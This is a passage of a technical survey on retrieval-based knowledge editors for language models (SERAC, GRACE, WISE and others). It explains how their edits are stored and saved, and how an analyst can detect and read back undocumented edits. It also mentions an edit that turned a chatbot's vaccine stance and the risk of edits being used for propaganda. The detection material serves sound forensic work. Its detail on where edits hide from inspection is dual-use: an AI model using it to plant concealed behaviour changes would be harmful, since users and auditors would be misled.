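If the release includes the cache as text, the analyst can read each edit directly. The text doesn't show exactly which wordings trigger an edit, but the analyst can test likely questions with the classifier. An edit can also be an instruction, which is less specific than a stored answer. With the single entry "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive", Mitchell and colleagues turned a chatbot that was mostly hostile to vaccines into one that praised them. The entry shows the intended opinion, but not the sentences the chatbot will produce. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that governments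 could require companies to use such edits for propaganda.

Embeddings are harder to read. The cache takes up about 3 KB per edit, roughly the size of one DistilBERT embedding (768 four-byte numbers). Lin's code stores the embeddings in a dictionary keyed by the edits' text, so saving the whole dictionary also saves the text. If the publisher removes the keys, an analyst with the classifier can still test guesses. A guess that matches the edit's wording, including the new answer, should reproduce the stored embedding almost exactly. A question that is only close in meaning should fall within the threshold distance, which reveals the subject but may leave the new answer unknown.

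SERAC can't run on embeddings alone, because its counterfactual model needs the text of the edit. If a release has no visible edit text but still gives edited answers, the text may be inside the code or on another machine, or the release may use a different editor.

If the whole wrapper runs on a server, someone who downloads the model gets only the unedited base model, and an inspection of the files will correctly find no edit. People who use the publisher's online service get edited answers. An analyst can put the same questions to the downloaded model and the service, but will see a difference only when a question triggers an edit or the two are set up differently in some other way.

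Response times might also help. In the question-answering experiment, one pass took 87 milliseconds with the base model alone and 92 with SERAC when the question was out of scope. In-scope questions took 31 milliseconds because the small counterfactual model answered them. This signal depends on the counterfactual model being smaller than the base model. In the fact-checking and conversation experiments, where the two were about the same size, in-scope and out-of-scope inputs took nearly the same time.

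### DEFER

Many later papers compare their methods with DEFER instead of SERAC. DEFER is a simplified version of SERAC that Hartvigsen and colleagues designed for their experiments on GRACE. Unlike SERAC, it stores no text. It works inside one layer, as GRACE does, but uses two single-layer networks. One takes the hidden state and gives the probability of overriding the layer, and the other produces the replacement output. Both are trained together as edits arrive.

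On a T5 model with 60 million weights, DEFER added 525,312 numbers, exactly enough for a 1,024 × 512 matrix and a vector of 1,024 numbers. The matrix has the same dimensions as the one it overrides, so an analyst would look for an extra tensor of that shape beside a much smaller one. Unlike SERAC's cache, these tensors would normally be in the state dict. The analyst could identify the layer from them, but they contain no readable question or answer. The analyst also couldn't count the edits, because they all share the same weights.

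DEFER's scores are a poor guide to SERAC's because DEFER lacks the stored text and separate training that SERAC depends on, although *MEMOIR* (2025) and Wang and colleagues both describe it as a reimplementation of SERAC. Hartvigsen and colleagues used F1, which reflects overlap with the correct answer, and measured 0.31 on their editing questions both before any edits and after 1,000 edits with DEFER. Wang and colleagues tested DEFER on Llama 2 7B and found that reliability fell from 0.68 after one edit to 0.03 after 1,000.

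### Later editors that store prompts

Mitchell and colleagues also tried SERAC without the counterfactual model, by placing the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt. T5-large often failed to use the edit, and edit success was 0.487 on basic questions and 0.278 on harder ones. Lin's code offers this variant. When it is used, the only extra tensors in the saved file are those of the classifier and the `scale` number.

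Prompting has since become a strong approach. In Singh's comparison on RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit, putting the retrieved fact in the prompt beat every other method on GPT-J 6B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Several recent editors store text but do not use the counterfactual model.

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduced LightEdit, which stores facts in natural language. For each question, a selector based on the text encoder XLM-RoBERTa-large keeps the facts it scores above 0.5. The unmodified base model then answers with these facts in its prompt, while a decoding rule lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. On zsRE questions, LightEdit scored 0.95 for both reliability and generalization, and above 0.99 for locality. It leaves a readable list of facts, the selector network and code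 that changes how the model chooses the first token of its answer.

KEDAS, described in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), stores each edit in three forms: a question with its answer, a statement, and a statement that uses another name for the subject. The memory therefore holds about three times as many entries as edits. When a filter finds an entry relevant to a question, the model runs with a LoRA adapter switched on. Other questions go to the unmodified base model. Tang and colleagues train the adapter once, before any edits, to teach the model to use retrieved facts. An analyst who finds the adapter without the text memory therefore can't tell from it which facts were edited later.

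For models that also take images as input, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) stores the image along with the question, the answer, a summary of the image, and worked examples. An analyst with that memory could see which image an edit concerns.

INLAY, the editor that Singh built for the routing tests, stores the question as a compressed embedding and the answer as a sequence of token numbers. When an edit applies, INLAY raises the score of each stored token in turn until the model produces the answer. If no edit applies, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the base model's. The analyst can decode the token numbers with the base model's tokenizer, and so may be able to read the new answer without knowing which question it belongs to.

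## GRACE: a codebook of hidden states attached to one layer

GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) stores its edits as vectors, whereas SERAC stores them as text. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed it for models already in use, whose mistakes are found one at a time. Each correction requires only the input the model got wrong and the right answer, with no paraphrases, set of training edits or auxiliary networks.

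### Keys, values and radii

GRACE wraps one layer of the base model and keeps a codebook beside it. Each entry in the codebook has three parts:

- The **key** is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed an edited prompt. GRACE copies it and does not train it.
- The **value** is a trained vector that replaces the layer's output.
- The **radius** sets how close a new vector must be to the key for the entry to apply.

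For each new prompt, GRACE takes the incoming vector $h^{l-1}$ and finds the nearest key $k_{*}$, usually by Euclidean distance $d$. If $v_{*}$ and $\epsilon_{*}$ are that key's value and radius, the layer's output is

$$h^{l} = \begin{cases} v_{*} & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_{*}) < \epsilon_{*},\\ f^{l}(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f^{l}$ is the layer with its base weights.

In a model that writes text from left to right, such as GPT-2 or Llama, GRACE checks only the last token of the prompt and replaces the output only at that position. Later tokens can use the replacement through attention. To train a value, Hartvigsen and colleagues ran up to 100 steps of gradient descent on the model's error for the desired answer, changing only the value. One vector can produce a long answer. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, each new answer was a whole sentence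 from Wikipedia.

### Adding, expanding and splitting

Every new entry begins with the same initial radius, which the user chooses. Before making an edit, GRACE measures the distance from the new vector to the nearest key and does one of three things:

1. **Add.** If the distance is greater than the nearest key's radius plus the initial radius, the two regions would not overlap, and GRACE adds a new entry.
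2. **Expand.** If they would overlap and the nearest key already gives the right answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius to take in the new prompt. It adds no entry.
3. **Split.** If they would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

In this invented example, the vectors have only two numbers and the initial radius is 1.

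| Edit | Vector | Distance to nearest key | Operation | Codebook afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK PM?" → Boris Johnson | (2, 1) | no keys yet | add | key (2, 1), radius 1 |
| "Who leads the UK government?" → Boris Johnson | (2, 2.5) | 1.5 | expand | key (2, 1), radius 2 |
| "Who is the French president?" → Emmanuel Macron | (4, 1) | 2 | split | key (2, 1), radius 1; key (4, 1), radius 1 |

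Suppose a user asks a question whose vector is (2.3, 1.4). This vector is 0.5 from the first key, which is inside the radius, so the layer outputs the Johnson value. A question about Peru at (9, 7) is almost 8 away from the nearest key, so the base weights compute the layer's output.

The third edit also undoes the second edit's correction. "Who leads the UK government?" still lies 1.5 from the first key, but that key's radius has shrunk from 2 to 1, so the question gets the base model's answer again, even though the value that would correct it is still in the codebook.

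### Counting keys and counting edits

The three edits in the example left two keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues report how far the two counts diverged in their main experiments.

| Model and task | Edits | Keys | Edits per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with 60 million weights, zsRE questions | 1,000 | 137 | 7.30 |
| BERT, sorting US Supreme Court opinions by topic (SCOTUS) | 381 | 252 | 1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL, correcting false sentences in biographies | 1,392 | 1,341 | 1.04 |

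The zsRE edits covered 200 questions, each worded five ways. GRACE had fewer keys than there were questions, so some keys must have covered several questions with the same answer. In the biographies, every correct sentence was different, so GRACE could rarely expand an existing key.

An analyst who finds 137 keys can therefore say that someone made at least 137 edits, since each key began with an edit, and that the edits have at most 137 distinct answers. The number of edits could be far higher. The number of keys also depends on the initial radius. In another run of 1,000 edits on the same T5 model, a small initial radius of 0.1 produced 547 keys.

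The edits worked well in these tests. On T5, the F1 score rose from 0.31 to 0.96 on the edited questions and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 on questions from the model's original test set. On GPT-2 XL, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) fell from 132.7 to 7.14 on the corrected sentences and hardly changed on general web text.

### Why test questions miss the edits

On T5, GRACE's edits carried over to some new wordings. Hartvigsen and colleagues held back a set of rephrased questions and checked after every edit whether each one fell within the radius of a key. With an initial radius of 0.1, about 60% eventually did. Edits in the second and fourth blocks generalized well, but edits in the sixth did not.

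The results on Llama 2 7B are very different. Wang and colleagues used GRACE as a comparison for WISE and edited the layer that projects back down in block 27, counting from zero. They measured the following on ZsRE questions:

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
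| 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Even the 0.36 after one edit may not show generalization. Wang and colleagues report the same accuracy for the unedited model on these questions, and GRACE would score about that if every paraphrase missed the key and got the base model's answer. Misses alone don't easily explain the lower scores further down. Either some paraphrases triggered the wrong edit, or the two figures were scored differently.

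Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by making 15 edits in a row and recording each paraphrase's distance to its nearest key. Conflicts between edits with different answers kept splitting the regions, and the radii shrank exponentially, leaving most paraphrases outside the regions. Generalization was low at every initial radius they tried (1, 3, 10 and 500). Their explanation is that the last token's vector in a left-to-right model summarizes a sentence's meaning poorly, so the vectors for two wordings of one question may be far apart. T5's encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, represents meaning better.

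With a locality of 1.00, general questions put to a downloaded model will probably not reveal the edits. When no key matches, even comparing exact probabilities with the base model's would show no difference. Questions on an edited topic rarely help either. After 1,000 edits, only 8% of paraphrased questions got the new answer, and the base model probably already answered some of those that way.

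The analyst needs almost the exact prompt, probably including its formatting. If someone made the edit on a bare question and the analyst asks it through a chat template, the last token is usually one of the template's markers instead of a question mark. Its vector is therefore different, and the edit may well not apply. Sending the question both with and without the template is worthwhile. The template's effect is inferred from GRACE's design, because Wang and colleagues did not test templates.

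The extra search also takes time. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that T5 with about 4,500 keys ran 1.32 times slower than without GRACE, and that the delay stayed the same as the codebook grew. An analyst could in principle measure this delay on any question, even one that triggers no edit, but would need the original model running on the same hardware and software for comparison. The relative delay may be much smaller on a model the size of Llama 2 7B.

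### What the EasyEdit code saves

The files are a better place to look, and their contents depend on the implementation of GRACE. EasyEdit, an open-source library of knowledge editors, includes a widely available one. A copy of its GRACE code that ZekunXi published on the Hugging Face Hub is enough to work out what each way of saving would keep. The details below apply to that code and may not hold for other implementations.

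The code replaces the chosen layer with a `GRACEAdapter` wrapper, which holds the original layer under the name `layer`. The down matrix in block 27 of Llama 2 7B is then named `model.layers.27.mlp.down_proj.layer.weight`. The wrapper also has its own `weight` attribute, which points to the same matrix.

Whether PyTorch saves such an attribute depends on its type. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Parameter*, a module automatically registers a `Parameter` assigned to it, but not an ordinary tensor. The matrix is a `Parameter`, so the state dict lists it twice, under the new name and under the standard name, `model.layers.27.mlp.down_proj.weight`. A tensor diff over shared names therefore shows every base-model tensor present and unchanged.

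The same rule separates the parts of the codebook:

| Part | How the code holds it | State dict | Pickled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down matrix | `Parameter` with two names | yes, under both | yes |
| Values | `Parameter` | yes | yes |
| Keys | ordinary tensor | no | yes |
| Radii | ordinary tensor | no | yes |
| Answers | Python list of token numbers | no | yes |
| Distance test | Python code of the class | no | only a reference to the class |

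PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) confirms the third column. A state dict contains a module's parameters and its persistent buffers, which are tensors registered for saving but not for training. The GRACE code registers no buffers, so the state dict omits the keys and radii.

Editing Llama 2 7B with this code and saving it in the ordinary way thus produces a checkpoint with two names that the base model lacks, one ending in `.layer.weight` and one in `.values`. An analyst can use these to identify the layer and count the keys, since the values tensor has one row for each key. But no software can reproduce the edits from the checkpoint, because it lacks the keys with which a new prompt would be compared. Transformers would build the standard model, report both names as UNEXPECTED and give the base model's answers. Plain PyTorch code instead stops at the extra names unless the programmer sets `strict=False`,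 which *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) describes as the option for ignoring names that do not match.

Some saving programs avoid writing the same numbers twice and may keep only one of the matrix's two names. If they drop the standard name, the file appears to lack a down matrix. A separate problem affects layers with a bias, a vector that the layer adds to its output, which GPT-2 has but Llama 2 does not. The wrapper restores the standard name only for the weight, so the bias remains under `.layer.bias`. A standard loader would find the bias missing and fill it with new numbers, which would change the model's answers on all prompts, not just the edited ones.

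Pickling the whole model saves the entire codebook but not the GRACE code. Inkawhich explains that a pickle stores only a path to the file that defines a class, so the recipient also needs that code in the expected place, either in the release or as an installed library. An analyst who inspects the pickle will see the reference to `GRACEAdapter`.

Another implementation could register the keys and radii as buffers, and the state dict would then contain the full codebook. The tensors would be easy to recognize by shape, whatever their names. With $n$ entries, the layer used here would give one tensor of shape $n$ × 11,008 and one of shape $n$ × 4,096, matching the widths of its input and output, plus $n$ radii. Custom model code or some other program would still have to supply the distance test.

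The code also departs from the published method in ways that affect the codebook. When it expands a region, one setting makes the radius equal to the measured distance, whereas the published algorithm adds the initial radius to the old one. The code also treats two answers as the same if their token IDs have the same average. For left-to-right models, this average appears to include a filler value, −100, for each token of the prompt. The same answer after a longer prompt would then have a different average, and the code would split a region that the paper's rule would expand. That could shrink the radii further and leave more keys than the published method would.

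### Size in Llama 2 7B

An entry for a down matrix in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 numbers for the key, 4,096 for the value and one for the radius, or 15,105 in total. The key is this long because GRACE wraps only the down matrix, whose input is the expanded vector inside the feed-forward layer, not the 4,096-number hidden state that passes between blocks.

A codebook of 1,000 entries holds about 15.1 million numbers, which take 60 MB in 32-bit format, against 28 GB for the whole model. The EasyEdit code's state dict would keep only the values, which take 16 MB. A single edit takes 60 KB. An analyst who looks only at the total size of a download could easily miss an addition this small, but a list of tensor names or files would show it. If the saving program writes the down matrix twice, the duplicate is a larger clue, at 180 MB in the same format.

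### Reading back the edits

Hartvigsen and colleagues present GRACE as more transparent than editors that change weights, because anyone can detach the codebook and inspect it. How much an inspection reveals depends on which parts survive, and researchers have tested only some of the methods.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the stored answers | pickled model, tokenizer | follows from the EasyEdit code |
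| Compare candidate prompts with the keys | keys, radii, base model | tested on T5 with known rephrasings |
| Decode the values through the later layers | values, base model | follows from the design |
| Recover the prompt from its key | keys, base model | tested only with vectors from every position |

The stored answers are the easiest to read. A pickled EasyEdit model has a list of token IDs for each entry, which the base model's tokenizer can turn back into text. If the list includes the filler values for the prompt, counting them gives the prompt's length in tokens. GRACE does not need this list to answer questions, so a publisher can delete it without affecting the edits.

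An analyst who has the keys can test guesses about the edits by running a candidate prompt through the base model up to the edited layer and measuring the distance from its hidden state to every key. One pass checks the prompt against the whole codebook, so it is practical to try every question in a public dataset, or a template such as "Who is the president of …?" with every country's name. Hartvigsen and colleagues did something similar on T5 when they recorded which key, if any, captured each held-back question. But they already knew the edits, and rephrasings have nearby hidden states in T5. On Llama 2 7B, a guess on the right topic but in the wrong words may be no closer to the key than an unrelated question.

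An exact guess should be easy to recognize because its distance from the key should be near zero, apart from small differences due to number formats and software. However, one setting in the EasyEdit code moves the key halfway toward the new prompt's vector when it expands a region. The moved key may not match any real prompt, so the test can fail.

Values can be useful even if the keys are gone, as in the EasyEdit state dict. An analyst can run the base model on a prompt, replace the layer's output at the last token with a stored value, and let the remaining layers finish. If the value produces the same answer after several different prompts, that is probably the answer it was trained to give. At a down matrix, however, the value replaces only what the feed-forward layer adds, and the rest of the hidden state still comes from the prompt. The value was trained to work with one particular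 prompt, so it may produce nonsense after others.

Recovering the prompt from its key is the hardest of the four, though recent work shows that the key probably contains enough information to do it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard conditions two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, both before and after training. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, in which no two prompts gave the same vector. The proof applies to the model's final hidden state and excludes some cases, such as quantized weights. A GRACE key comes from inside an earlier layer, but there is no obvious reason it would identify its prompt less well.

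The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, can find the tokens one at a time because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the first vector, then moves on to the second position, and so on. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2's, a prompt of ten tokens takes at most 320,000 attempts.

SIPIT needs the vectors from all ten positions, but a GRACE key is only the vector from the last one. An analyst therefore cannot confirm the first token before guessing the second, and there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues state that recovery from the final vector is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. If the analyst knows all but one token of the question, however, 32,000 attempts are enough.

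*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a related method on GPT-2, again with vectors from every position. The method adjusts an artificial token vector until the model's output matches the target, then looks for real tokens near that vector. With its widest search, it recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. Most of its mistakes were on common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered every prompt in the same comparison and was up to 47 times faster.

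In their measurements, the remaining error was around $10^{-11}$ when the method had recovered a prompt correctly, and roughly ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of a prompt with a wrong token. An analyst who finds the right prompt for a key can therefore expect a clear confirmation, at least if the key was saved in full precision.

Słowikowski and Majewski describe two older methods, Vec2Text and GEIA, which recover text from a single sentence embedding and typically require a separately trained inversion model. That approach might suit GRACE because the base model is public. An analyst could run millions of prompts through the model, record the vector that enters the edited layer each time, and train a network to turn these vectors back into text. Even an imperfect reconstruction would narrow down the prompts to test against the key if it included the right person or country.

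## WISE: an edited copy of a layer beside the original

GRACE gives each edit its own vector, and on Llama 2 7B that vector rarely takes effect when someone rewords the question. Wang and colleagues introduced WISE in 2024, hoping that edits trained into a full value matrix instead would generalize as ordinary weights do. WISE trains a copy of the model's matrix and leaves the original unchanged. The original is the main memory, the copy is the side memory, and a router chooses between them for each prompt.

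A release that contains both matrices therefore shows the layer before and after the edits. An analyst can subtract one from the other without the base model.

### Two matrices and one score

WISE copies the value matrix $W_v$ of one feed-forward layer and trains the copy, $W_{v'}$. In the main experiments on Llama 2 7B, the layer is in block 27, as in the GRACE tests on that model.

For a prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the activation, the expanded vector that the layer multiplies by its value matrix. The router computes the score

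$$\Delta_{\text{act}}(x) = \lVert \mathcal{A}(x)\,(W_{v'} - W_v)\rVert_2,$$

where the double bars give the length of a vector. The layer's output is then

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{out}}(x) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{A}(x)\,W_{v'} & \text{if } \Delta_{\text{act}}(x) > \epsilon,\\ \mathcal{A}(x)\,W_v & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\epsilon$ a threshold that WISE saves during editing.

The score is the distance between the two matrices' outputs for the same prompt. If it is small, the choice of matrix hardly matters, and the router uses the original.

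This example uses an invented layer with three activation values and two outputs. The original matrix and its edited copy differ only in the second row, which is (0, 2) in the original and (3, 6) in the copy, a difference of (3, 4). The threshold is 18.

| Prompt | Activation | Activation × difference | Score | Matrix used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK PM?" | (1, 5, 0) | (15, 20) | 25 | copy |
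| A question about Peru | (4, 0.4, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | original |

The first prompt activates the changed row strongly, and the second barely activates it. In a real WISE edit, the changes are scattered over the whole matrix, so no single row acts as the trigger.

### Training the copy to respond to the right prompts

At the start the two matrices are identical and every prompt scores zero. Training has to teach the copy the new answers and also raise the scores of edited prompts well above those of everything else. WISE does this by adding a margin loss to the usual loss for the desired answer:

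$$L_a = \max(0, \Delta_i - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta_e) + \max(0, \gamma - (\Delta_e - \Delta_i)).$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the score of an edited prompt and $\Delta_i$ is the score of an irrelevant one. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$. The loss penalizes irrelevant prompts that score above 5, edited prompts that score below 20, and any pair in which the edited prompt scores less than 10 above the irrelevant one. For example, if an irrelevant prompt scores 8 and an edited one 14, the three penalties are 3, 6 and 4.

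Training may not reach these targets. After each edit, WISE records the edited prompt's score and keeps the lowest so far as $\epsilon$. One edit that trains badly can therefore lower the threshold for every prompt. If three edits score 31, 24 and 9, the threshold is 9, and an unrelated question that scores 9.5 will go through the copy.

The margins are also fixed numbers, while activations vary in size from model to model. This might help explain why WISE lost locality on Qwen 2.5 7B in Fang and colleagues' tests, although the same margins worked well for Wang and colleagues on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

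WISE also trains each edit with random text in front of it, using ten short passages that the model generates. Without these prefixes, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.15 lower and generalization was 0.17 lower. A WISE edit is therefore probably less sensitive than a GRACE edit to a chat template or a preceding sentence, though the experiments did not include chat templates.

### Random masks and merging

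Training thousands of edits into the same weights makes them interfere with one another, while spreading only a few edits over a whole matrix can make it overfit to them. To avoid both problems, WISE divides the edits into groups, called shards, and gives each shard its own random part of the matrix.

With the standard settings there are two shards. WISE makes two copies of the side memory and draws a random mask for each, selecting 20% of the entries. While it trains a shard, only the selected entries can change. The other 80% stay exactly as they were in the original. (*MEMOIR*, an editor from 2025, derives its masks from the input instead.)

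Two random masks that each cover 20% of the matrix share about 4% of its entries. Wang and colleagues found that some overlap helps. In a test with five shards, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.73 when the masks could overlap and 0.64 when they could not. They suggest that the shared entries anchor the copies to each other when WISE combines them.

WISE combines the copies with Ties-Merge, an existing method for merging models. Ties-Merge subtracts the original matrix from each copy to get two sets of changes. Then, for each entry, it drops small changes, picks the dominant sign where the copies disagree, and averages only the changes with that sign. The invented changes below show the possible cases.

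| Change in copy 1 | Change in copy 2 | Merged change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 | only copy 1 changed the entry |
| +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.03 | signs agree, so the result is the average |
| +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.05 | the positive change is larger |
| +0.0001 | 0 | 0 | too small to keep |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | neither mask selected the entry |

WISE adds the merged changes to the original matrix to produce the final side memory. In a test with 100 edits, merging with Ties gave a reliability of 0.85, while plain averaging gave 0.63, probably because averaging halves every change that appears in only one copy.

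### WISE-Merge and WISE-Retrieve

The version described so far, WISE-Merge, always ends with one side memory, however many edits it holds, while WISE-Retrieve keeps several. For each prompt, WISE-Retrieve scores every side memory and uses the one with the highest score if that score exceeds the threshold.

Keeping the memories separate avoids some interference but requires choosing the right one. After 3,000 edits, WISE-Retrieve picked the correct side memory only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because all the edits came from the same dataset, so similar questions produced high scores in several memories at once. To address this, they replay some earlier edits while training a new side memory, so that it learns to score them low. In their conference slides, they report 88% accuracy with replay.

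Without replay, WISE-Retrieve scored slightly higher than WISE-Merge after 3,000 edits, averaging 0.73 against 0.71 across reliability, generalization and locality. Perfect selection would have raised the average to 0.82.

WISE-Merge adds 0.64% to the parameters of Llama 2 7B and about 3% to the time per query, and neither figure grows with the number of edits. WISE-Retrieve's added time per query does grow, to about 7% after 3,000 edits. In the paper, 4% is WISE-Merge's increase in graphics memory while the model runs, but the conference slides give it as the growth in parameters. The added parameters take up 180 MB in 32-bit format, but an analyst who relied on the slides would look for more than 1 GB.

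### Results and typical mistakes

These are the scores on ZsRE questions, with the locality questions taken from a different dataset, Natural Questions.

| Model and version | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, no margin loss | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 7B, no margin loss | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
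| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The margin loss lowers reliability somewhat but prevents most of the damage to unrelated answers. Reliability and generalization also stay close together, unlike with GRACE.

Finding edits made by the two editors therefore requires different kinds of questions. General questions will probably miss both kinds of edit, but an analyst who suspects a particular topic has a good chance of triggering a WISE edit by asking about it in their own words.

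When WISE fails, the edited model often gets only some of the answer's tokens right. One edit named Aki Kaurismäki as the designer of Lahti Town Hall, and the edited model answered "Wime Kaurismäki". Another was meant to produce "Lockheed Shipbuilding" but produced "Leez Shipbuilding". If a model that otherwise spells well garbles names on one narrow subject, that may be a reason to look for an edit, although unedited models also invent names.

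WISE's performance depends heavily on which layer is edited. Editing block 26 gave about 80% reliability and generalization with perfect locality, while blocks 0, 1 and 31 worked badly, with locality as low as 0.096. An analyst searching for an undocumented WISE edit in a 32-block model should check the middle and later blocks first.

### Finding the pair and subtracting it

The copied down matrix has about 45.1 million entries and takes up 90 MB in 16-bit format, in a checkpoint of about 14 GB. Each further side memory in a WISE-Retrieve release adds 90 MB. A list of tensor names and shapes will show the addition clearly, because a model with 32 blocks will have 33 matrices with the shape of a down matrix.

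If the new tensor has an uninformative name, the analyst can find the matrix it was copied from by comparing it, entry by entry, with each of the 32 down matrices. Most entries in a side memory should match the original exactly, because the masks prevented them from changing. Entries in matrices from different blocks match only by coincidence.

An entry falls outside one 20% mask with probability 0.8 and outside both masks with probability 0.8² = 0.64. At most about 36% of entries (16.2 million) should therefore differ from the original, and the remaining 28.9 million should match bit for bit. The share that differs may be lower, because Ties-Merge drops small changes and rounding to 16 bits can erase others.

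Other settings give other shares. For $k$ masks that each select a fraction $\rho$, the upper limit is $1-(1-\rho)^k$. Wang and colleagues tested several combinations on 1,000 edits:

| Masks | Share selected by each | Expected share changed, at most | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 36% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 51% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 70% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 67% | 0.73 |

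Since these all work about equally well, a publisher has no strong reason to keep the standard settings, and an analyst shouldn't treat 36% as a signature of WISE. The scatter of the changes is a better clue. With two 20% masks and no losses from trimming or rounding, each of the 11,008 value vectors should have about 1,475 changed numbers out of 4,096, and nearly all the vectors should have between 1,380 and 1,570. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer would normally change almost every number. The random masks would also keep the changes from forming the rank-one pattern that a ROME edit leaves.

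These calculations are inferred from the design and depend on two assumptions. The first is that WISE merged only once. If it merges again with newly drawn masks, the limit rises to 59% after two rounds and 74% after three. If it reuses the old masks, the limit stays at 36%.

The second assumption is that nobody has requantized the checkpoint. Many quantized formats store one scale for a whole block of weights, so a changed entry can alter the rounding of its unchanged neighbors. The two matrices would still be very similar, but a reader could no longer infer much about the masks from the count of exact matches.

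Subtracting one matrix from the other doesn't show which is the original, because the router's formula gives the same score if the two are swapped. Tensor names aren't reliable evidence either, since a publisher can choose them freely. The model code shows which matrix the router uses when the score is above the threshold. If the analyst has a trusted copy of the base model, comparing hashes identifies the original.

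### The router as a detector

The difference matrix shows which weights changed, but it is little help in identifying the subject of the edits. The routing score is a more direct guide. When a prompt scores below the threshold, the model uses only the base weights. So if the release follows the published design, any prompt it answers differently from the base model must have scored above the threshold.

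An analyst can use this as follows:

1. Subtract the original value matrix from the copy.
2. Run a large set of candidate questions through the base weights, as far as the edited layer, and record each activation.
3. Multiply each activation by the difference matrix and take the length of the result.
4. Sort the questions by score. For those at the top, generate one answer with the original matrix and one with the copy, and compare them.

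The first three steps need no generated text, and the extra multiplication takes little compute compared with running the model. The fourth step shows the new answer beside the old one. If they agree, the question is probably a false alarm.

How well this works depends on how far apart the scores are. Wang and colleagues plotted the scores for 1,000 queries from the ZsRE experiment. Almost all unrelated questions scored below 10, and the router accurately sent edited prompts and their unseen paraphrases to the side memory. In a second experiment, with 600 edits that corrected false sentences in biographies, almost all unrelated texts scored below 20. A cutoff that suits one release may therefore be too low for another, so the analyst should look for a gap in the scores instead of using a fixed number.

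The plots test the router in normal use. The experiment did not include a search for unknown edits, which would be harder for two reasons. The first is that a search would involve many more questions. If one unrelated question in 10,000 scored above the threshold, a scan of a million would return 100 false alarms, while a test of 1,000 might show none.

The other is that the unrelated questions came from a different dataset, with a different style. Someone searching for an edit about one dam will have many questions about other dams on the list, and the test provides little evidence of how those would score. WISE-Retrieve's trouble choosing between its side memories suggests that similar questions can all score high. The highest scores may therefore identify only a type of question, not a specific fact. That would still narrow the search, and comparing answers in the fourth step should then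 separate the edited fact from similar ones.

Paraphrases of an edited prompt usually score high too, so the candidate list doesn't need the prompt's exact wording, as it would with GRACE. It still needs a question on the right subject, so the public datasets and filled-in templates that suit GRACE would be a sensible start. An analyst could also try to generate candidates by changing a prompt's words step by step to raise its score, since the score can be calculated from the model's activations. This is untested for WISE, and the search might find nonsense that scores high without resembling any edit.

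The formula is for a single activation vector, but a prompt has one at every token, and the published equation doesn't specify how to combine them. Without the release's router code, the analyst may have to try the last token, an average over the prompt and perhaps the maximum.

With WISE-Retrieve, the analyst can repeat the scan for each side memory. WISE fills the side memories in order, so if the files or the code preserve that order, the analyst could also tell roughly which edits came earlier.

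### What a working release has to include

Running WISE requires both matrices (or one of them and the difference), the threshold, and code for the router. The public code is in zjunlp's *EasyEdit* (2024), which also includes GRACE. The library provides a function, `apply_wise_to_model`, that attaches WISE to a model, and a settings class, `WISEHyperParams`. The standard loading commands in Transformers don't call this function, so the edits need custom model code to work after ordinary loading. A leftover settings file with the values 5, 20, 10 and 0.2 would be a strong hint of where the edits came from.

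As with GRACE, an ordinary save keeps only the parts that the program has registered. It can therefore omit the side memories of WISE-Retrieve if the program holds them in a plain Python list, and the threshold if it is an ordinary Python number. An analyst who has the code should check how both are stored.

An incomplete release can behave in several ways:

| In the checkpoint | Model after standard loading | What the analyst can work out |
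|---|---|---|
| Both matrices and the threshold | base model, with a warning about the extra tensor | the difference, the scores and the exact routing rule |
| Both matrices, no threshold | the same | the difference and the scores, but only an estimate of where routing begins |
| Only the original matrix | base model | nothing, since the edits are gone |
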